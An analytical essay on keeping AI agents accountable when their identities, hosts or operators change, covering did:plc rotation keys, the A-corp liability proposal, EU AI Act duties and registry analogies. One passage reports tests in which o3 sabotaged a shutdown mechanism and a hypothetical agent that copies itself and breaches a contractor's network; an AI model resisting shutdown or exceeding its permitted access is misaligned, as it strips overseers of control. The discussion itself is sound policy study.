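If firm A goes out of business, the DID remains valid until someone with a rotation key deactivates it. The program may keep running for as long as someone has paid for the machine. There may be nobody left to revoke the credentials that firm A issued, so suppliers would have to rely on expiry dates. A supplier with an unpaid invoice would have to claim against whatever assets firm A left, and having the right DID would not increase the amount available.

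If firm A's agent has an identifier based on a domain and the domain's registration lapses, a stranger can buy the domain, publish a new A2A card at the old address and receive messages meant for the agent. A did:plc identity does not pass to the domain's new owner in this way, although its handle may stop working.

**Keys held by the agent.** If the only rotation key is in the agent's own wallet, firm A can stop the program but may be unable to deactivate the DID or name a new host. A court could order firm A to hand over the key only if firm A had a copy. The cloud company or a thief may also have copied the key.

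A portable identity does not make an agent responsible for its own debts. Chan and colleagues start from the fact that AI agents are not legal entities. An operator that gives away its keys makes the agent harder to control, and that is a poor reason to excuse the operator from the consequences.

### Proposals for legal liability

Legal scholars disagree about whether it is enough to find the humans behind an agent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable human principals without making the system a legal person. In its account, courts routinely infer intent or assign it to someone for practical reasons, and have never needed to look inside a mind to find it. On this view, the supplier's main problem is proving that the purchasing agent belonged to firm A.

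Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this kind of proof "thin" identity and think the law will need more. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of them has used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. The user barely knew what was happening, so punishing the user would do little to prevent a repeat.

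Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to give agents their own incentives. The law would first need "thick" identity, a way to tell which collection of models, copies and memories is pursuing one set of goals. Copies make this difficult. In tests by Palisade Research, which they cite, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues suggest that some models may care what happens to their copies. If so, shutting down one copy while others keep running would be a weak penalty.

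Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would work as follows:

1. The owners register the company and disclose who they are.
2. The company receives a digital certificate, which the owners give to an AI manager.
3. The manager can grant limited permissions to other agents.
4. The law treats an action as the company's only if it carries the certificate.
5. If an agent causes harm, the victim can sue the company, and a court can take its money and computing power.

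Arbel and colleagues expect the AI manager to supervise other agents carefully, because it needs the company's resources to achieve its own goals. Companies whose agents work against one another would run out of money, and those that survived would behave like single agents with stable goals.

An A-corp's certificate would not depend on its account host, so moving from H1 to H2 would not change who was liable. A sale would be much harder to hide, because a change of ownership would take effect only once the parties had recorded it publicly.

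The disclosure rules are the more convincing part of the proposal, since company and property registers already work in similar ways. The prediction about AI managers is more speculative, because it assumes that they will respond to losing company assets much as human managers do. An A-corp could also become another disposable pseudonym if owners could move the assets out of one company and register the next. The public record of owners would help suppliers notice this, unless the real owner paid someone else to register in their place.

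Governments have begun to consider companies of this kind. On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its congress a bill to create "automated companies" run by AI agents. The companies would have to include "Automatizada" in their names and would be liable for harm their agents caused. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support the idea but criticise the bill for leaving out registries, keys and disclosure of owners. Without these, a victim might have a right to compensation but no way to find out which company's agent was responsible. They also want registration to be compulsory in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare.

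### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (official text on EUR-Lex) gives companies duties according to their role. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the two main roles as provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If firm A built the purchasing agent for itself, it is both. If it bought the agent from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and firm A is the deployer. H1 only stores the account, so it is probably neither.

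The Act's duties on logs, human oversight and withdrawal apply to "high-risk" systems and are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. Older guidance, including the paper by Kurtz and Krawiecka, still gives the original date of 2 August 2026.

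| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Build the system so that it records events automatically | Provider of a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | The same |
| Make human oversight possible, including a way to stop the system | Provider of a high-risk system | The same |
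| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Deployer of a high-risk system | The same |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Provider of a high-risk system | The same |
| Suspend use of a system that appears to present a risk, and report it | Deployer of a high-risk system | The same |

The duty in the first row applies whatever the level of risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. A supplier's employee who chats with the purchasing agent should therefore already know that it is an AI system. But the notice does not have to identify the system or its operator, so it does not help the employee find firm A.

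The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment but not buying laptops, so the other duties will probably never apply to the purchasing agent. Suppose instead that firm A buys a recruitment agent from a vendor, and the agent contacts applicants through an account at H1. On 15 March 2028 it rejects an applicant. On 2 April firm A moves the account to H2, and in June the applicant complains.

Firm A is still the deployer and the vendor is still the provider. Firm A must keep its logs of the rejection until at least 15 September, wherever the account is. This duty does not cover H1's access logs, because firm A never controlled them, so firm A would be wise to ask for a copy before it leaves. The employees who oversee the agent will need access to the account at H2, and if they relied on H1's administrator to suspend it in an emergency, they will need a new arrangement.

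If the vendor then discovers that the agent breaks the rules, it has to correct the agent or take it out of use for all its customers. Asking H2 to take down the account would not meet this duty, because the program could keep rejecting applicants. The vendor would find its customers through its contracts, with or without their agents' DIDs.

Firm A would not avoid these duties by moving the account abroad. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Act applies globally to companies that place AI systems on the EU market. The Act also covers deployers based in the EU, wherever their account host is.

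A new operator changes the legal position far more than a new host does. If firm B buys the recruitment agent and uses it, firm B becomes the deployer. If it also puts its own name on the agent or substantially modifies it, it becomes the provider and takes on the heavier duties. It also becomes the provider if it turns an ordinary purchasing agent into a recruiter. The original provider must normally give the new one information, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes an exception for providers that had expressly ruled out turning their system into a high-risk one.

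Firm A might instead sell only the DID and the account, and keep the recruitment program. Firm B would then get the agent's reputation without its logs, and firm A would still have to keep the logs from its own period of use. An applicant who complained to the account's current owner would reach firm B, which had never used the program that rejected the application.

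## Rules that could keep a move accountable

Firm A can move the purchasing agent's identity to another host, or sell it to another company, without telling the people who rely on it. Regulators have dealt with similar problems before. Domain names and telephone numbers stay the same when they move to another provider, and ships keep their identifiers when they change flag. All three have rules that help outsiders keep track of them.

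### Domain names: a lock during disputes

A company registers a domain name through a registrar and can later transfer it to another registrar. For each ending, such as .com, a registry runs the central database and carries out these transfers. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, binds registries and registrars by contract.

ICANN's *Transfer Policy* (2024) gives domain name holders a right to move their names to another registrar. If the old registrar does not respond to a transfer request within five days, the transfer goes ahead. The old registrar may refuse over unpaid fees for the registration itself, but not to collect other debts. It must refuse if a court orders it to, or if it knows of a pending trademark complaint about the name.

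Trademark owners bring these complaints under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP). ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2013) set out how the lock works:

1. The trademark owner files a complaint with a dispute provider that ICANN has approved.
2. The provider asks the registrar to lock the name. According to ICANN's report on the lock, the provider first checks that the complaint is not bogus.
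3. The registrar has two business days to apply the lock, and must not tell the holder about the case until it has done so.
4. The provider sends the complaint to the holder, who has 20 days to respond.
5. The lock stays until the case ends. If the complainant withdraws, the registrar must lift the lock within one business day.

ICANN's guidance for registrars describes the lock as three status codes, which prohibit transferring, updating and deleting the name. The holder's website and email keep working.

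The secrecy in step 3 prevents "cyberflight", in which a holder switches registrars as soon as a complaint arrives. Domain Incite's *First registrar "breached" UDRP lock rule* describes an early enforcement case from 2016, in which ICANN cited an Indian registrar for failing to lock a name within two days, even though the holder had not moved it. The case is evidence that ICANN enforces the rule, but nobody seems to have measured how much cyberflight the lock prevents.

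Other locks apply even when there is no dispute. A registrar may refuse a transfer within 60 days of a name's registration or last transfer, and may impose a 60-day lock after a change of holder. A working group of the GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for domain endings such as .com, found these locks too strict. It recommended removing the lock after a change of holder, which GNSO (2025) classed as a high-impact recommendation, and cutting the other two periods to 30 days (ICANN, 2025). According to the domain wholesaler OpenSRS, ICANN's board had still not acted on the recommendations more than a year after the GNSO's council approved them.

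Similar rules for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Rule for domain names | Equivalent for the agent |
|---|---|
| The registrar locks the name before telling the holder | Everyone with a rotation key stops signing changes |
| The name keeps working | The account keeps working, perhaps with a label warning suppliers of the dispute |
| Both registrars keep evidence of the transfer and produce it within five days of a request | H1 and H2 keep their records of the move and give them to the investigator |
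| The registry reverses a transfer if a court orders it | Someone with a higher-ranked key cancels the move within 72 hours |

The first and last rows cause the most trouble. If firm A has its own rotation key, it cannot take part in a lock it is not supposed to know about. A court may also order a domain transfer reversed weeks later, long after the did:plc recovery window has closed. PLC Directory's specification has no lock, so to enforce one, the directory would have to start refusing correctly signed changes to disputed identities.

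Even a perfect lock would do less for agents than it does for domain names. A trademark dispute is about the name, which the lock prevents from being transferred. But the supplier's dispute with firm A is about what a program did, and firm A could immediately run a copy of that program under a new DID. The lock would keep the old identity available as evidence, but it wouldn't stop the agent from running.

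### Telephone numbers: a record of the current carrier

In the United States, people can keep their telephone number when they change carriers. A central database, the Number Portability Administration Center, links each transferred number to a routing number that identifies the switch now serving it. When someone calls a transferred number, a carrier along the route looks up the number in a copy of the database and sends the call to that switch. Police can use the database to find out which carrier to ask for a subscriber's details.

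The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires carriers to complete simple phone number transfers within one business day. The old carrier cannot use a customer's unpaid bill as a reason to refuse. People routinely change carriers under this system, but easy transfers have also helped criminals. A thief who impersonates a customer can move the customer's number to another carrier and receive the security codes that banks send to it. In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules requiring mobile carriers to authenticate customers more securely before a transfer and to notify them of transfer requests.

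The PLC directory already does something similar for account hosts, and its public log lists both past and current hosts. But a telephone carrier usually has billing records that identify the customer, while an account host may know nothing about an agent's operator. A closer equivalent would be a register linking each agent's DID to its current operator and to whoever stores its private logs, with the dates of every change. Like the registry that Chan and colleagues describe, it could keep operators' names confidential.

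Copying would make such a register less reliable. A telephone number normally leads to one customer's service, whereas firm A could run 20 copies of its program with three cloud companies, all posting through the same account. If the register had only one entry for the runtime host, it would be wrong for most of those copies. The register would need an entry for each place the program runs, and only firm A could supply those entries.

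### Ships: a permanent number and a history file

A ship's International Maritime Organization (IMO) number is supposed to stay with the hull until it is scrapped, even if the ship changes its name, owner or flag. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, has required the number since 1996 for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage and cargo ships of at least 300. The owner must mark it permanently on the ship.

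The number has seven digits, the last of which guards against copying errors. To check the number 9074729, an inspector multiplies the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and adds the results:

(9 × 7) + (0 × 6) + (7 × 5) + (4 × 4) + (7 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 139

The last digit of the total, 9, matches the last digit of the number. Anyone can make up a number that passes this test, so an inspector also has to compare the number with the ship's records.

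Since 2004, SOLAS has also required most large ships on international voyages to carry a history file, the Continuous Synopsis Record. It lists the ship's flags, names, registered owners and managing companies, with dates. When a ship changes flag, the old flag state sends a copy of the file to the new one. Nobody may alter or erase earlier entries, and the ship must make the file available to inspectors.

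These rules depend on honest registries and regular inspections, which some ships avoid. In December 2025 the United States seized the tanker *Skipper* near Venezuela. Guyana's maritime authority said the ship was flying Guyana's flag without being registered there. Despite the false flag and an earlier change of name, the ship's permanent IMO number still connected it to the *Adisa*, which the US Treasury had sanctioned in 2022.

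Some ships also use a false number. In 2025 a tanker reached Malaysia from Venezuela using the identity of the *Varada*, a ship that breakers in Bangladesh had scrapped in 2017. A history file cannot expose this fraud unless someone compares the file with the actual ship. These are individual cases that someone discovered, so they do not show how often such fraud succeeds.

For an agent, the equivalent would be a permanent DID with a history file of its operators and hosts, which each new operator must continue and cannot edit. The PLC log already keeps such a history for hosts and keys. But a ship has only one hull, with a number an inspector can read, whereas two companies could run identical copies of the purchasing agent, each with the same history file, and both copies would be genuine. An operator can also discard a DID at no cost, while a shipowner who wants a new record needs another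 ship.

### Who should hold the rotation keys?

Firm A could keep one rotation key, leave one with H1 and give a third to a custodian, such as a law firm or an escrow company. The order of the keys would then decide who could overrule whom. The table compares two possible orders. In both, any cancellation has to happen within the 72-hour window.

| Event | Operator, custodian, host | Custodian, operator, host |
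|---|---|---|
| The host makes a harmful change | The operator or custodian can cancel it | The operator or custodian can cancel it |
| The operator disappears and the custodian takes over | Anyone who has the operator's key can cancel the takeover | Nobody can cancel the takeover |
| Someone coerces the custodian into making a change | The operator can cancel it | Nobody can cancel it |
| The operator moves the agent to escape a dispute | Nobody can cancel it | The custodian can cancel it |

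**The host misbehaves.** If H1 replaces all the rotation keys with its own, firm A or the custodian can restore the identity and remove H1's key under either key order. The custodian is useful here because it may notice the change when firm A's staff are away. Neither key order prevents H1 from publishing forged orders with the agent's signing key. To stop that, firm A or the custodian would also need to move the account to a new host, which would replace the signing key.

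**The operator disappears.** Firm A collapses on 1 June, and at noon on 2 June the custodian moves the account to an archive and removes firm A's key. If firm A's key ranked first, a former employee with a copy of it would have until noon on 5 June to cancel the change. After that, the custodian would be in control. If the custodian's key ranked first, its change would be final at once. In either case, the custodian should copy the public record before deactivating the identity.

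**The custodian is coerced.** A criminal threatens the custodian's staff into moving the agent to a server the criminal controls. If firm A's key ranks first, firm A can cancel the move and remove the custodian's key. If the custodian's key ranks first, firm A cannot cancel the move. Even if the criminal left firm A's key in the list, the criminal could make the custodian cancel any later change firm A signed.

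If firm A can undo what a criminal forces the custodian to do, it can also undo what a court orders the custodian to do, because the protocol cannot distinguish between the two. The court would then have to act against firm A directly, which may be difficult if firm A is abroad.

Putting the operator first seems the better default for most agents, since a mistaken or corrupt custodian could otherwise take the identity permanently. It makes more sense to put the custodian first when suppliers give an agent credit and need protection from its operator, but the custodian then has to watch the directory constantly.

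### Requiring two approvals

None of these orders can make two parties agree before a change takes effect, because under did:plc the holder of any rotation key can make a change alone. Adding a key gives another party that power. Firm A would have to arrange joint approval outside the directory.

One way to require two approvals is to split a private key into three shares, held by firm A, the custodian and a trade association. Any two of them can then produce a signature together without reassembling the key, using a technique called threshold signing. The directory receives one ordinary signature, so it needs no new features. A simpler way is to keep the whole key with a signing service that waits for two approvals, but everyone would then have to trust that service.

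To see the effect, suppose that each party has a 2% chance in a given year of having its key or share stolen, and separately a 2% chance of losing it, and that these events are independent:

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can change the identity | Chance that nobody can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate rotation keys | 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% | 0.02³ = 0.0008% |
| One key that needs two of three shares | 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12% | 0.12% |

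Joint approval makes theft about 50 times less likely to succeed, but makes the identity about 150 times more likely to get stuck. The figures overstate the danger of separate keys, because a higher-ranked key can cancel some thefts in time, and understate the danger of shared ones if, for example, all three parties use the same cloud company.

Joint approval would handle most of the events in the earlier table. Neither H1 nor a coerced custodian could act alone. If firm A disappeared, the custodian and the association could retire the agent together. But this works only if the joint key is the identity's sole rotation key or ranks first among several. If it is the only one, no higher key can reverse a mistake. The directory's log also would not show which two parties had approved a change, so those parties should keep their own signed record.

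### A signed handover record

When firm A sells the purchasing agent to firm B, the PLC log may show nothing more than a new key. The two firms could fill this gap with a statement that they both sign, using company keys that suppliers can already link to their legal names. For example, it might contain:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's DID |
| Old and new operators | Firm A and firm B, with their company registration numbers |
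| Time of handover | 1 September 2027, 12:00 UTC |
| Directory change | The hash of the operation that replaced firm A's key |
| Unfinished business | 14 open orders, for which firm A remains responsible |
| Credentials | Firm A's ordering credential revoked; firm B's issued |
| Private logs | Firm A's logs up to the handover are with the custodian |

With this record, a supplier that received an order at 11:50 on 1 September would know to contact firm A, even if the goods shipped after noon. To cover gaps, the record should also include a rule that firm A stays responsible until firm B has signed. If only the account host changes, firm A could sign a shorter statement confirming that it is still the operator.

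The record is good evidence of what the two firms agreed, but it does not bind the supplier. In most legal systems, a debtor cannot pass a debt to someone else without the creditor's consent. Otherwise, firm A could sign its unpaid bills over to a shell company. Firm B might be such a company, with a valid registration number and no assets, so suppliers would still have to check who was behind it before giving it credit.

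Dishonest operators have a reason not to publish a handover. A custodian with the highest-ranked key could cancel any change to the operator's key that arrived without a handover record. Suppliers could also cancel the agent's credit whenever the directory showed a new key without an explanation. These checks would inconvenience honest operators who replace their keys for security, but they could publish a signed statement that the operator had not changed.

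Publishing the record in the agent's own repository is convenient, but the new operator could delete it there. Both firms and the custodian should therefore keep copies, and firm A should send one to every supplier with an open order.

### Depositing private logs before a move

Firm A could also give the custodian an encrypted copy of its private logs before it moves or sells the agent. The investigator of the 400 laptops could then get the model's outputs and tool results even if firm A had closed its cloud account. H1 could deposit its access logs too, which firm A cannot do for it.

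A deposit made on the day of the move would come too late to prevent tampering. If firm A deleted the laptop order from its logs on 30 March and deposited the logs on 2 April, the custodian would receive a false history with no visible gap. Daily hashes sent to the custodian throughout March would expose the deletion, but they would not reveal an action that firm A had never logged.

Receipts could help reveal those omissions. Suppose the custodian gives each order a number when the agent places it, and the supplier refuses any order without one. If the custodian has issued ten numbers but the deposited logs contain only eight orders, the investigator knows two are missing. This protects only against omissions by firm A, since a supplier in a kickback scheme could accept an unnumbered order.

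The deposit needs clear conditions for release. The custodian might open the logs on a court order, or when firm A and the supplier both agree, and destroy them after a fixed period. Splitting the decryption key between the custodian and another party would stop either from reading the logs alone. Even so, a store of many firms' negotiations and prices would attract thieves. For an agent that only asks for quotes, the risk may well outweigh the benefit.

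### Drake's registry for agents

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes a registry for agents modelled on the domain name system. It is an individual's draft, dated 27 October, which the IETF has not adopted. It divides the work between three kinds of organisation:

- **A governance authority** sets policy and accredits the other organisations.
- **A single registry operator** keeps the authoritative record of every identity.
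- **Competing registrars** enrol agents and issue them short-lived access tokens.

Each agent gets a permanent identifier, made up of "id-" and 20 random consonants, that no one may reassign. The agent proves control of the identifier with an enrolled key. At the two highest levels of assurance, the key must be inside a security chip or hardware token that the manufacturer has certified, and each device can support only one identity, even after that identity is retired. An operator who abandons a bad record would have to buy another device to return at the same level. But the lowest level accepts ordinary software keys, so the rule deters operators from starting over only if suppliers insist on hardware.

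To move the purchasing agent from registrar R1 to registrar R2:

1. R2 gets a fresh, single-use challenge from the registry.
2. The agent signs the challenge together with its identifier and the details of the transfer.
3. The registry checks the signature against the agent's enrolled key and makes R2 the agent's registrar.

The agent does not need R1's consent, so it can leave even if R1 is offline. If the governance authority suspends R1, the agent's record stays in the registry until the agent chooses a new registrar. Most AT Protocol accounts lack this protection, because their hosts hold the only rotation keys.

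An agent can also turn on a "sponsor hold", which blocks transfers and key changes until its registrar releases them, though the registrar cannot make changes itself. The hold would slow down a thief who had gained the use of the agent's key. Only the agent can turn it on, unlike the lock in a domain dispute, so a supplier with a complaint could not use it to stop firm A from moving.

The registry would give an investigator little help in identifying an agent's operator. Drake bars operators' contact details from the registry's records and does not require an agent to have a human operator. A registrar may collect these details, and the investigator would then have to ask the registrar for them. In the May 2026 version, Drake included an optional operator email address in the central record, but not in public search results.

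Control also passes with the hardware token, so firm A could sell the agent to firm B by handing over the token, and the registry's record would not change. For some key upgrades, Drake requires the old and new keys to sign the same fresh challenge. The signers of a handover record could use this method to prevent anyone from reusing an old signature, but they would still need to establish which companies held the two keys, because the method proves only control of them.

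The draft gives nobody the power to revoke an identity. In May, Drake allowed a dispute process to decommission an identity enrolled with fabricated evidence. Under the October version, decommissioning any identity requires the agent's own key. If firm A disappeared along with the key, the registry would keep listing the purchasing agent as operational indefinitely, though a supplier could still refuse to deal with it.

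To help with oversight, the record can include an optional field for the date an agent's keys or registrar last changed. For 30 days after any such change, a supplier could demand payment in advance, much as domain registrars may refuse to transfer a recently moved domain. This would not catch a sale in which only the token changed hands.

The transfer rules are still untested. Drake's reference registry can create and check identities, but it cannot yet transfer them or change their keys. Drake also runs both services that the draft lists as accepting these identities, so there is no evidence so far that independent companies want them.

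### Objections to these rules

A host could lock in customers who were about to leave by encouraging complaints against them, or a competitor could use a complaint to freeze firm A's agent during a busy season. The domain system limits such abuse by checking complaints before the lock and lifting the lock quickly when a case ends. It also confines UDRP complaints to a narrow question about trademarks. An agent lock would need similarly narrow grounds, such as an unpaid order above a certain value, rather than a general complaint that the agent behaved badly. Even experienced policymakers find it hard to choose the right length for a lock, as the GNSO's attempt to cut the 60-day periods suggests.

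**Surveillance.** A handover record reveals who bought an agent and when, and a log deposit may contain customers' private messages. Drake acknowledges that a permanent identifier makes an agent's activities easy to connect and can indirectly expose the agent's users. The draft lets agents opt out of most public lookups and does not require a central log of their activity. Confidential registers and encrypted deposits reduce the exposure further, but this protection depends on the organisations that hold them resisting improper requests.

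These rules would create a new central power, because someone has to decide when a lock applies, whether a handover record is good enough and which registrars may operate. Drake accepts a single registry because competing ones would each let the same device obtain another identity. A new operator could take over using a backup held in escrow, but before accepting new changes it would have to account for every change confirmed to registrars since the backup.

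Drake's limits on central power also make it hard to act against one agent. A court could force the governance authority to remove a registrar's accreditation, but this would interrupt service for all of that registrar's agents. The targeted agent could then move to another registrar with the rest. A directory that could lock individual identities would avoid this problem, but a government could also use the lock to silence a critic's agent.

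None of these rules affects an operator who uses no registry, custodian or handover record. Reid and colleagues argue that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close some gaps in coordination, and such gaps are likely to be widest on open networks. Shipping has the same problem with false flags, but ships eventually have to enter a port, where officials can inspect them.

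Suppliers, payment companies and marketplaces could act as the port by refusing credit to agents without a verified operator. This would put pressure on the purchasing agent, which cannot do its job without suppliers. It would have almost no effect on an agent that posts spam or copies public web pages, because its operator needs nothing these businesses could withhold.
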